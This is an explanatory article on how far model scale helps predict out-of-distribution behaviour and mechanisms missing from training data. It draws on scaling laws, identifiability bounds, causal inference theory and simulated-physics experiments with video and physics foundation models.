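# Model scale and the prediction of behaviour whose mechanism is missing from training

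## What the question asks

A machine-learning model is a program that learns to make predictions from examples. Such models usually predict better with greater scale, which means more adjustable numbers in the model, more examples, or more computation for learning. It is less clear how much scale helps when a model has to predict behaviour whose mechanism (the process or rule that produces it, such as a law of motion or a chemical reaction) appears in the examples only weakly, only under other conditions, or never.

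Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video-generating models on simulated clips of a ball crossing the screen at constant speed. Speeds in training ran from 1 to 4, in the simulator's units. Given the first three frames of a new clip, the model had to generate the rest. For balls within the training range, the largest model in the main comparison, trained on the most data, missed the true velocity by 0.012 on average, close to the 0.010 that comes from measurement alone. In other test clips the balls also moved at constant speed, but they were faster (up to 6), slower, larger or smaller than any in training. On these the average error was 0.427, and neither more clips nor more parameters reliably reduced it.

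A case like this raises two questions. One is whether a larger model, or one trained on more of the same data, will predict what fast balls do when it has seen only slow ones. The other is whether a researcher who has measured several small models can predict what a much larger one will do. Both involve extrapolation, the prediction of stronger or more distant cases from weaker or nearer ones, but the model extrapolates across ball speed and the researcher across model size. The two questions can have different answers. For example, a researcher might correctly predict that a model ten times the size will still get fast balls wrong.

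### Training, loss and scaling laws

Most of the models at issue are neural networks. A network turns an input into a prediction through a long series of simple calculations. Its parameters are the numbers in those calculations that training can adjust, and they start at random values. During training, the software compares each prediction with the true answer, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, makes the change and goes on to the next batch of examples. This procedure moves the parameters towards whatever values lower the error, and no step in it refers to causes.

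The loss measures this error, and its definition depends on the task. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models*, Trikha, Chu and colleagues (2025) train networks to predict the energy, forces and stresses in a material, and their loss is a weighted sum of the errors in each. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, by giving a probability to every candidate. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.61 if it was one in a hundred. Researchers usually report the average loss on examples held back from training, because a network can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting.

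Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the average loss falls along a smooth curve as the models grow. A fitted curve of this sort is a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave it a form that much later work has adopted. When data are plentiful, it reduces to

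L(N) = E + A/N^a

Here L is the average loss, N is the number of parameters, and E, A and a are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The full formula has a third term, of the same form, for the amount of data. The loss approaches E but never falls below it, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^a is the excess above E, and the exponent a sets how quickly that excess shrinks as N grows.

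For Hoffmann and colleagues' models, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives E ≈ 1.69, A ≈ 406.4 and a ≈ 0.34, from a fit to more than 400 training runs. The formula gives the values below with these constants. The last column gives the loss as a geometric mean probability per token.

| Parameters | Excess, A/N^a | Loss, L(N) | Probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.354 | 2.04 | 13% |
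| 10 billion | 0.162 | 1.85 | 16% |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 1.76 | 17% |

Each tenfold increase in size reduces the excess to 46% of its previous value, so halving it takes about 7.7 times as many parameters. The floor corresponds to a probability of about 18%.

A scaling law describes an average over data like the training data. Test cases from the same range and mix as the training examples are in-distribution; cases outside that range or mix are out-of-distribution. For the models of Kang and colleagues, a new ball at speed 3 is in-distribution and a ball at speed 6 is out-of-distribution. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) states that a standard scaling law applies only to the training distribution on which researchers fitted it. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, also tie each fit to one family of architectures and one training recipe. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations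 of the Scaling Law*, point out that both the floor and the slope can change when the distribution does.

Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web text that differed from the training set. As the models grew, the loss on these texts fell almost in parallel with the loss on the training distribution, staying higher by a roughly constant amount. So scale helps beyond the exact training mix. This may not hold when a mechanism is missing from training, though, because English prose from different sources shares nearly all of its grammar, vocabulary and subject matter.

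Averaging the loss can hide a failure. Suppose a mechanism matters for one token in 10,000, and failing to predict its effects adds 5 to the loss each time. The average rises by 0.0005, whereas the step from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters in the table lowers it by 0.19. Weather forecasting has the same difficulty. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* notes that extreme events are rare by definition and contribute little to aggregate scores. A model can therefore score very well overall and still handle them badly.

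The curve helps researchers forecast a larger model, but only within limits. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test in which the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted to training runs with little computation, was used to predict the loss of runs with much more. Its predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened. Particular skills are harder to forecast than loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) described models whose loss was predictable but whose specific capabilities were not, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) still treated the problem as open.

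### Four ways for a mechanism to be missing

"Missing from the training data" covers several situations, and scale does not help equally in all of them.

The training data may show the rule over too narrow a range. In the fast-ball case, the data include many balls that keep their speed, but none moving at speed 6.

In other cases, the training data include the same rule operating elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the April 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which was unprecedented there. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but so rare that it is absent from the available record. A weather model trained on global data may still have been trained on comparable storms in other regions, and translocation means using what it learned from those storms to predict the locally unprecedented one. Combinatorial generalisation is a related task in which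 each element appeared in training but the combination did not, as when familiar objects fall and collide in a new grouping.

A mechanism can also be faint, meaning that it is present in the training data but accounts for very little of what they show. For example, a pendulum's period is nearly the same for all small swings but grows slightly for wide ones, by 7.1% between a swing of 10 degrees and one of 60. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six existing video models to clips of hanging objects shaken by an earthquake. In those clips, the effect that lengthens the period accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement. Five of the six models still reproduced it, provided they were first given two seconds of true motion. The models had already been trained on other video, which may have included swinging objects, although none could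 produce a normal swing before the adaptation.

The pendulum effect is small in every clip, whereas other mechanisms are faint because they appear in few examples. For these rare mechanisms, we can calculate the benefit of scale fairly exactly. If a feature appears in a fraction q of examples, the chance that D independent examples include it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^D, as Zhao and Ren set out. For a one-in-a-million feature, a million examples give a 63% chance, and ten million make it practically certain.

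A model must retain a feature as well as encounter it in training. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a mixture of 32 tasks, some of them very rare. They proved that, in this setting, the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of the task multiplied by the feature's weight within it. A wider network also keeps features with lower utility. In a narrow network, updates from common tasks overwrite what the network learned from a rare task before the next example of that task arrives. They found the same pattern when they mixed new tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

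In both formulas, this help stops when the feature's frequency is zero. The chance of seeing the feature is then zero for any amount of data, and its utility is zero for a network of any width. The mechanism is wholly absent in this case, leaving no trace from which a model could infer it. For example, suppose a model trained only on clips of balls crossing the screen at constant speed has to predict how a dropped ball falls. Every possible strength of gravity fits those clips equally well, so any correct prediction would be due to the model's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some continuations of the data over others.

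It is often hard to tell whether a mechanism is barely present in the training data or wholly absent, because the training sets of commercial models are vast and mostly unpublished. Kang and colleagues trained their models from scratch because they could not have known whether the internet videos used to train an existing model included their test cases.

In any of the four situations, the training data may describe a mechanism in text without showing it at work. For example, a language model can be trained on a physics textbook that explains that a pendulum's wide swings take longer, but on no record of a pendulum in motion. Only a test can show whether a model that can state this rule will also use it to predict an actual swing. A video model trained without text may predict the swing better.

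### Two expectations

Many researchers expect that learning to predict well enough forces a model to learn causes. A network has too few parameters to store every case separately, so as the cases grow more numerous and varied, the rule that generated them becomes the most compact way to predict them. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) takes this view of video models, which it says learn physical principles implicitly, purely by observing massive video collections. The same hope motivates the many foundation models (models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) that scientists are building for biology, physics and robotics. The pendulum result of Li and colleagues supports it well, because the correct departure from simple swinging emerged even though their training objective included no law of motion.

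The opposing expectation is that a model can predict very well by learning correlations that hold only within its data. Kang and colleagues trained a model on clips of red balls and blue squares. When given a blue ball, the model turned it into a square within a few frames. Blue things had always been square in the training clips, so relying on that correlation had not hurt the model's predictions there. *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* argues more generally that many incompatible mechanisms produce essentially the same relationships in the observed data, so predicting well is not enough to show that a model has found the true mechanism.

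Both camps can cite the step from Kepler to Newton. Kepler's laws accurately predicted the positions of the planets, and Newton's later explained the same orbits along with cannonballs and tides. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) uses the comparison to introduce work by Keyon Vafa of Harvard and colleagues, who tested whether predictive models had made the same kind of step. The models had done so in very simple artificial worlds, but mostly not in more complex ones. For example, models that could accurately predict the legal moves in the board game Othello did badly at inferring the full arrangement of the pieces. Vafa said the tests concerned what models had done so far, and he left open what they might do later.

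Much of the disagreement is about how varied real training data are. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any finite window of observations, infinitely many processes agree inside it, to any chosen tolerance, and diverge outside it. An optimist can accept this and reply that the internet contains many windows, each of which rules out some of the false candidates. That reply is fair only if the mechanism has left traces in some of those windows. The amount of data is therefore a poor guide to what a model can infer. A single clip of a ball moving at speed 6 would refute the idea that balls never go faster than 4, but another million clips of balls moving at 4 or slower would not.

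## Why a good fit to the training data leaves other behaviour undetermined

Two rules can agree closely wherever anyone has measured them and differ enormously elsewhere. For example, x² and 4^(x−1) both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and in between they never differ by more than about 0.26. At x = 10 the first equals 100 and the second 262,144. Rough measurements taken between 1 and 2 give little basis for choosing between the two rules, and a model fitted to the wrong one will have almost no extra error in that range but a very large error at x = 10.

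Aguilar and colleagues, who use this pair in one of their experiments, define such agreement precisely. The training window is the range of inputs that the training data cover. Two processes are observationally equivalent on that window, to a tolerance e, if the typical (root-mean-square) difference between their outputs there is at most e. The definition does not limit how far their outputs can differ outside the window.

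### How much data it takes to choose between two processes

Suppose that one of two known processes produced the data, and a researcher or an algorithm has to work out which. There are n measurements, each with random, normally distributed noise of standard deviation s. Aguilar and colleagues prove that, in the worse of the two cases, the chance of picking the right process is at most

Φ(t/2), where t = e√n/s

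Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It equals 0.5 at z = 0 and approaches 1 as z grows.

The formula has a geometric explanation. Each process predicts n values, which we can treat as a point in n-dimensional space. The points for the two processes lie about e√n apart. Noise moves the measurements away from the true point, and the best rule is to pick whichever point is nearer to the measurements. This rule fails only if the noise carries them more than halfway towards the wrong point. Noise along the line between the points has standard deviation s, so the rule succeeds with probability Φ(e√n/2s).

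The table gives the bound for s = 0.1.

| Measurements (n) | e = 0.01 | e = 0.001 | e = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 52% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 56% | 50% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 50% |

More data therefore help whenever the mechanism makes the processes differ even faintly within the window, although a difference one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many measurements to detect. If e is zero, the mechanism is absent from the window, and no amount of data can distinguish the two processes better than chance.

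The bound does not depend on model size. It covers every rule that uses only data from the window, including the usual practice of choosing the model with the lowest loss on held-back examples. A larger network may come closer to the bound because it can fit small differences more accurately, but it cannot exceed it. Beyond that, only an inductive bias that happens to favour the true process can help.

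A related result is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Averaged over every possible way of labelling the unseen cases, all learning algorithms do equally well on them. The usual answer is that the real world is not an arbitrary list of labels, and that assumptions such as smoothness make learning possible. Aguilar and colleagues point out that this answer does not help with their problem, which arises with only two candidates, even if both are perfectly smooth. Data from beyond the window, even slightly beyond it, does help.

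### The sine experiment

Their main demonstration uses sin(x) and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, a sum of powers of x that approximates the sine near zero. The two nearly coincide between −π and π. The gap is widest at the ends of this range, and at x = π the polynomial is 0.007 while the sine is 0. Outside the range, the polynomial grows to about 12 at 2π and about 796 at 3π, while the sine stays between −1 and 1.

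Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on values of sin(x) from the window and tested it between π and 3π. They then trained an identical network on the same values, but with sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x. Both networks had an error of 0.3% inside the window. They also tried two foundation models without further training: TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data, and TimesFM, which continues time series. The table shows the average error outside the window as a percentage of the average size of the true values, so a model predicting zero everywhere would score 100%.

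| Model | Error with x as input | Error with sine and cosine supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

The change of inputs works because sine and cosine repeat. The point x = 7 lies outside the training window, but it has the same sine and cosine as x = 0.72, which lies inside the window, so the network no longer has to extrapolate.

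One of the new inputs is the answer itself, so the experiment does not show that any model discovered that the function repeats. It does show that the choice of inputs can determine how a model extrapolates without changing its fit to the training data. Even suitable inputs are not always enough. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on noisy values of x² and supplied logarithms, which turn the curve into a straight line. Outside the window, a straight-line fit had an error of 3.2%, while a neural network had an error of 83.3%.

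TimesFM did fairly well from the raw series alone, with an error of 8.9%, apparently because its earlier training had biased it toward repeating patterns. But when given values from the polynomial, it also continued them as a sine wave, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial. Broad training can therefore supply a useful inductive bias, and the same bias leads to wrong predictions when the true process is the less common one.

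The sine data contained no noise, so the bound set no limit here, and in principle the measurements were enough to rule out the polynomial. Standard selection methods still had trouble. In 300 trials, Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation, which repeatedly tests on held-back training data, to choose between sine-and-cosine inputs, two sets of polynomial inputs and the raw x. It chose sine and cosine 244 times and a polynomial the other 56. In another test, on functions of several repeating variables, they supplied sines and cosines whose frequency was 10% too low. The error inside the window was 0.004, lower than the 0.008 that the correct frequency gave, but outside the window it was about 30 times higher.

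A similar problem arises when researchers try to recover a system's equations from its motion. *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (2025) gives the example of a simple pendulum, whose regular motion covers too few of its possible states to fix the equations uniquely. A pendulum that always swings to the same height repeats the same positions and speeds, so a longer recording adds nothing new. The paper argues that discovery requires chaos, meaning motion that never settles into a repeating path and so visits many more states. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) disagrees. It finds that, for a fixed list of candidate terms, chaos is neither necessary nor an obstacle, and that discovery depends on whether the motion visits states where the remaining candidate equations differ. It also finds that equations with none of the true terms can predict held-back data perfectly. This could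 happen, for instance, if x² + y² equals 1 all along the observed path, because an equation with 1 − y² in place of the true x² would make identical predictions there.

### Seeing and doing

In the examples so far, the missing evidence lies at other values of x or in other states. Evidence can also be missing because nobody has intervened, that is, deliberately changed one part of the system. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) examines this limit using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme, which sorts questions about causes into three layers. The first layer covers what we observe, such as how often treated patients recover. The second covers what would happen if we acted, for example by treating everybody. The third covers what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment.

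The causal hierarchy theorem is that complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions at the next layer unanswered for almost every system of causes. "Almost every" here means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions for the step from seeing to doing. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) likewise proves that observations never determine every effect of intervening without added assumptions.

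An example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how two systems can produce all the same observations. In the first, one fair coin flip determines whether a patient receives a treatment and another determines whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In the second, patients belong to four equally common types that nobody can observe.

| Patient type | Treated in practice? | Recovers in practice? | Recovers if everyone is treated? |
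|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In both systems, half the patients are treated, and half recover in both the treated and untreated groups. If a hospital began treating everyone, the recovery rate would stay at one half in the first system but rise to three quarters in the second. The treatment would help only type 2 patients, who never receive it. Medical records from the two systems would be statistically identical, however long they were, so a model of any size trained on them would have no evidence that the treatment could work.

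Passive data can also make a treatment that is harmful overall look beneficial. In another of their examples, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if no one did. The drug helps the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. Doctors mostly prescribe it when they see a symptom that only resistant patients develop. A model trained on the hospital's records could predict survival accurately for as long as doctors kept prescribing this way, but its predictions would fail as soon as a health official ordered the drug for everyone.

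Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference remains possible despite the theorem. Researchers can often work out the effect of an intervention from passive data if they already know something about which variables influence which. In the drug example, an analyst who knew that prescriptions depended only on the symptom could recover the 25% figure from the same records. The analyst would calculate survival among treated patients separately for those with and without the symptom, then weight the two results by how common the symptom is. But the records alone do not establish that the symptom is the right thing to adjust for. The analyst would have to learn that from another source, such as an experiment or a conversation with the doctors.

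### Systems that no algorithm can learn in general

A different kind of limit applies even when data are unlimited and come from every part of the system. A University of Cambridge news report described problems that even the most powerful AI cannot reliably solve, no matter how much data it has. The report is based on a more specific result in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024), which studies algorithms that try to find a system's spectrum from snapshots, each pairing a state with the state one step later. The spectrum is roughly the set of frequencies at which the system oscillates and the rates at which its patterns grow or die away.

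They prove that, for each of two classes of system, no algorithm converges to the correct spectrum for every member as its data increase. The first class consists of continuous, reversible motions on a disc that preserve area, much as frictionless systems do. The second consists of smooth, reversible motions along a line segment. Even algorithms that use randomness cannot guarantee more than a 50% chance of converging. The proof constructs "adversarial" systems by altering a system's behaviour in ways that remain consistent with the data.

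In the first class, the difficulty is that long-run averages can settle arbitrarily slowly, so no general rule can determine when an algorithm has enough data. In the second, it is hard to separate a system's temporary behaviour from its permanent behaviour. Neither difficulty depends on model size. Like the bound of Aguilar and colleagues, though, these results concern the worst case. A particular system may still be learnable, and an algorithm that never finds the spectrum may still predict the next few steps well. The paper suggests a parallel with language models that drift into error over long outputs, but its own tests are on oscillators, fluid flows and sea ice.

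Colbrook and colleagues also show that learning becomes possible again if the system preserves area (or its equivalent in other dimensions) and there is a known limit on how sharply its next state can vary with its present one. Their algorithm then converges and supplies error bounds. With only one of these assumptions, learning can still succeed in stages, for example by increasing the number of snapshots without limit before increasing the number of quantities measured. In practice, no project can complete the first stage, and there is no general rule for combining the stages.

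When trained on satellite records of Arctic sea ice, the algorithm made more accurate forecasts beyond one month than IceNet, a deep-learning model with about 44 million trainable weights. The algorithm used at most about 260,000 parameters and trained in under a second on a laptop. This is only one application, but it shows that a method suited to the structure of a problem can outperform a much larger model.

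### Whether scale cures causal confusion

These results allow for the worst case, so it is unclear whether they matter for a large model trained on much of the internet. Some critics of scaling argue that they do, because such a model may still mistake a correlation in its data for a cause, an error called causal confusion.

In the critics' standard example, people wearing shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time in sunny weather and 25% of the time otherwise, and the model has no information about the weather. If it is sunny on 80% of the occasions when people wear shorts in the training data, the model will learn that someone in shorts has a 77% chance of buying ice cream. In a place where it is sunny on only 20% of those occasions, the correct prediction is 38%. Adding data from many more places only changes the average that the model learns. The error is worse if someone uses the model to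 make decisions, since persuading people to put on shorts will not sell ice cream. The critics expect such errors to be common, because companies train models on fixed datasets and then deploy them as agents, whose actions create situations that the datasets did not contain.

One reply is that a large and varied data set usually contains clues to the hidden variable. A model might infer the weather from a date, a place name or a mention of sunscreen, and then make a separate prediction for each case. Such data also include records of interventions, such as clinical trials, policy changes and people trying things out. The critics respond that a model can guess at many hidden variables, and that without labels or interventions nothing in its training confirms which guess is right. In the case of Type 2 patients, the records contain no clues that they exist.

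Another reply is that text often states causes outright. A language model is trained on statements that the moon causes tides and that correlation is not causation, and on many reports of experiments. Most people learn their science this way too, without ever running a controlled trial. Sceptics doubted that language models could reason reliably enough to use such statements, but that doubt has weakened considerably as the models have improved. Even so, this helps only if somebody has already discovered the mechanism and written it down, and the reply hardly applies to models trained only on video, weather records or protein sequences.

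A third defence is based on compactness. If the true rule is the shortest way to account for varied data, models should drop false correlations in its favour as they grow. This is plausible where the data contain enough exceptions to make a false pattern a longer account than the true rule, but it gives no assurance where there are no exceptions. In the example of the two coins and the four patient types, the simpler account is that the treatment does nothing, and a model biased towards simple accounts will be wrong if the other account is true. TimesFM made a comparable mistake when it continued the polynomial as a sine wave.

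Finally, further training on the results of its own actions may quickly correct a confused model, and a larger model might need fewer such results. The critics accept that this could work, but they warn that further training on passive data may only replace the old correlations with new ones. How much interaction a large model needs is an empirical question.

### What a robust agent must have learned

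Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what must be true of an agent that does cope with changed conditions. Their agent makes a decision using partial information and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Its regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible.

The changes they consider are local interventions, which alter a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a given value, shifting it by a constant or reversing a yes-or-no answer. They also allow random mixtures, such as applying one intervention 30% of the time and another 70%. They prove that if an agent decides optimally under all of these, then in almost all environments a full causal model of everything that influences the score can be reconstructed from its decisions. The method is to gradually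 change the proportions of a mixture until the agent's best decision switches, then calculate the underlying probabilities from the exact proportion at which it switched. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions under these changes.

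One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have already received some treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how that treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. The theorem implies that a medical AI with the same ability must have learned a similarly accurate causal model, whatever its architecture or training method.

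The assumptions are strong. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and in the main setting it is told which change has occurred. Its decision must not affect the state of the world that determines the score, so the result covers classifying an image but not steering a car. Richens and Everitt expected that this last restriction could be removed, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title indicates that it extends the result to such cases. They also expected that an agent robust to fewer changes would have learned some causal facts, but not a complete model.

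The theorem does not show that any particular training method will succeed, though it gives some support to optimism about scale, since training on many different environments rewards a model for learning their causes. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data do not determine the causal model, an agent cannot learn it and cannot achieve this kind of robustness. In their simplest case, a model learns from examples how a label and a feature, such as a disease and a symptom, occur together. Without further assumptions, no number of these examples establishes whether the disease causes the symptom or the reverse. Data collected after someone has changed how common the disease is can settle the question in principle, even without diagnoses, because the symptom will change in frequency only if the disease causes it.

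## Experiments with simulated physics

In a simulation, researchers know every rule and decide which cases a model trains on. They can leave out a range of speeds or a group of objects, then compare the model's predictions for the omitted cases with the correct outcomes. Such experiments show whether the failures that theory allows occur in practice, and whether greater scale prevents them.

### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

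Besides the constant-speed test, Kang and colleagues ran two others. In one, two balls collided without losing energy, and in the other, a ball moving sideways fell under gravity. For each of the three tests, they trained models of 22.5 million, 89.5 million and 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips. Software then located the balls in each generated clip by their colour and calculated their velocities.

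Larger scale reduced errors on all three kinds of motion when the test clips came from the trained range. At constant speed, the average velocity error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with the fewest clips to 0.012 for the largest model with the most. Outside the trained range, errors were about ten times as large or more in every setting, with no clear pattern. For the model with 89.5 million parameters, the error was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. Kang and colleagues also trained a model with 456 million parameters on the largest set of constant-speed clips, and it did no better.

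In each test case, the three opening frames gave the models enough information to work out how fast a ball was moving. A model that had learned that balls keep their speed would only have had to continue the motion.

### Signs of copying

To find out what the models were doing instead, Kang and colleagues trained some of them only on balls with speeds of 1 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4. When the opening frames showed a ball at an intermediate speed, the models tended to speed it up or slow it down until its motion resembled the training clips. When the gap between the two speed ranges was narrower, most predictions were correct. Including some intermediate speeds in training also helped, even though the total number of clips stayed the same.

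Collisions followed a similar pattern. The researchers left certain combinations of the two balls' initial speeds out of training. Errors stayed small when trained combinations surrounded the missing ones, but were large for combinations outside the trained region.

Another experiment trained two models on clips of balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4. In the first model's clips, the balls moved only from left to right. The second model's training set also included mirror images of those clips, in which the balls moved from right to left. The researchers then tested both models on slower balls, with speeds of 1 to 2.5. The first model tended to make them too fast. The second sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction just after the opening frames, although no ball in either training set did so. The velocity of a slow rightward ball lies between those of the fast leftward and fast rightward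 balls in the training clips, so a model that imitates similar cases may imitate a leftward one.

The blue ball turned into a square in a series of experiments by Kang and colleagues on which features make a training clip count as similar to a test case. For each pair of features, they trained a model on two of the four possible combinations and tested it on the other two. In all 1,400 tests of colour against shape, the object kept its colour and changed shape. It also kept its colour in all 202 tests of colour against size, and changed size. From least to most likely to change, the features were colour, size, velocity and shape. The two features in each experiment always went together in the training clips, so the clips gave no reason to favour either one. The order therefore describes the models' inductive bias, and it may help explain why video models often fail to keep an object's shape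 constant.

These results show that predictions drift towards the training cases, but they do not establish that a model stores individual clips and looks them up. A smooth curve fitted to the same data could drift in much the same way.

The failure also depends on the type of model. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) used the same simulator to test a model designed to learn how a scene changes over time. Although this model was much smaller and trained only on cases within the range, it extrapolated far better on five physics tasks than a standard video model of the kind Kang and colleagues used. The training clips therefore contained enough information for a model with a suitable inductive bias to extrapolate better.

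### New combinations of familiar objects

Scale improved combinatorial generalisation much more. Kang and colleagues tested this with a simulator in which objects such as balls, bars and jars fall and hit one another. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the rest, with 100,000 clips per combination. People judged whether the generated clips looked physically plausible.

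| Parameters | Combinations in training | Clips in training | Implausible clips, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 600,000 | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 24% |

In every case, only 2% or 3% of clips looked implausible for combinations that had appeared in training. The six combinations in the smallest set showed every pair of object types together at least once, but this was evidently not enough for the model to handle new groups of four.

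The number of clips rose along with the number of combinations, so either could explain the improvement. Variety is the more likely cause, because every model trained for the same number of steps and the number of clips per combination never changed. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the two separately in image recognition experiments and found that success on new combinations depended on the diversity of the data, not simply its amount. With enough combinations, models learned to represent an image as a sum of parts. A red cube, for example, might be represented as one component for red plus another for cube. Uselis and colleagues proved that a model with this structure can generalise perfectly from a few combinations, but they found that widely used image models had it only partly.

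Kang and colleagues saw a simple version of the same ability in their own models. In each clip of one training set, either a blue square moved or a red ball bounced off a wall, while the other object stayed still. When both moved at once in a test clip, the model generated both motions correctly.

The improvement from 67% to 10% is substantial, but the test was easier than the one with fast balls. The largest training set included 60 of the 70 possible combinations, so each new one resembled many that the model had already seen. The test also required only that the results look plausible to a human judge, which is a looser standard than having the right velocity.

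### Waves, flows and chemical reactions

Chu and colleagues asked whether models made specifically for physics do better. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026), they tested five foundation models on eight equations, which describe processes such as waves, swirling fluids, spreading populations and reacting chemicals. They took small, medium and large pretrained versions of each model and trained them further on these equations. They also trained a medium-sized version of each model on the equations from scratch. Given five frames of a simulation, each version had to predict the next ten.

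The researchers varied the complexity of the starting state and the time between frames, with five settings for each. For the wave equation, the starting state had between one and five bumps. Each simulation ran for about 100 frames, and the models received either every frame or only every second, third, fourth or fifth. The system changes more between frames when the steps are longer. The models trained on three of the 25 pairings, as the grid for the wave equation shows.

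| Bumps at the start | Every frame | Every 2nd | Every 3rd | Every 4th | Every 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both new | New start | New start | New start | Both new |
| 2 | New step | Trained | New pairing | New pairing | New step |
| 3 | New step | New pairing | Trained | New pairing | New step |
| 4 | New step | New pairing | New pairing | Trained | New step |
| 5 | Both new | New start | New start | New start | Both new |

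The equation is the same in every cell, so the models had trained on the mechanism but not over the full range. The five opening frames also show how quickly the state is changing, so a model that had learned the equation could in principle adjust to a new time step.

To measure how much a change of conditions hurts a model, Chu and colleagues used a ratio that they call ShiftDamage:

ShiftDamage = error in the test cell / average error in the three trained cells

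Both errors in the ratio are for the same model and equation. If a model's error is 0.02 in the trained cells and 0.10 in another cell, its ShiftDamage there is 5. In the hardest cells, ShiftDamage reached about 7 to 8. The next table gives averages over all models and equations when the three trained cells supplied equal amounts of data. An error of 1 would mean the typical mistake was as large as the true values.

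| Test conditions | Average error | Average ShiftDamage |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.225 | 1.00 |
| New pairing | 0.282 | 2.57 |
| New start | 0.287 | 2.55 |
| New step | 0.428 | 4.75 |
| Both new | 0.419 | 4.75 |

An unfamiliar time step did much more harm than an unfamiliar starting state, but the size of the effect depends on the measure. With a new step, the average error nearly doubled, while the average ShiftDamage was nearly 5. ShiftDamage is a ratio, so it is very sensitive when the familiar error is tiny, as it was for the equation of population spread, where an increase from 0.01 to 0.08 would count as 8. The median ShiftDamage for a new step was only 1.9, so a minority of severe cases accounts for much of the average.

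Larger models were usually somewhat better. The large version had the lowest error of the three pretrained sizes in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and equation, and its median improvement over the small version was between 7% and 8%. However, medium and large versions did worse than the small one in 20 of 80 comparisons. The error more than doubled in the most extreme cases, which involved the Poseidon model and the population equation. Nine of the 20 came from one model, MORPH, so the risk that a larger version does worse seems to depend heavily on the model's design. These comparisons average the error over all 25 cells, including the trained ones.

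When the time step was new, average ShiftDamage rose from 4.22 for the small versions to 6.28 for the large ones. This ratio often rose even though the large versions had lower error everywhere, because their error fell most in the trained cells.

Changing the mix of training data also had little effect. When Chu and colleagues gave more weight to the most complex of the three trained cells instead of the simplest, the error with a new time step fell from 0.436 to 0.424. The total amount of data stayed the same, and neither mix included a time step outside the original range.

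### A faint effect in an earthquake

Li and colleagues' earthquake experiment gives a more favourable result, for a mechanism that was present in training but hard to notice. The training set contained 5,206 simulated clips of lamps hanging from a ceiling during recorded earthquakes. The six video models received the ceiling's movement and had to generate the lamp's movement. The researchers kept the models' original parameters fixed and trained only small added components.

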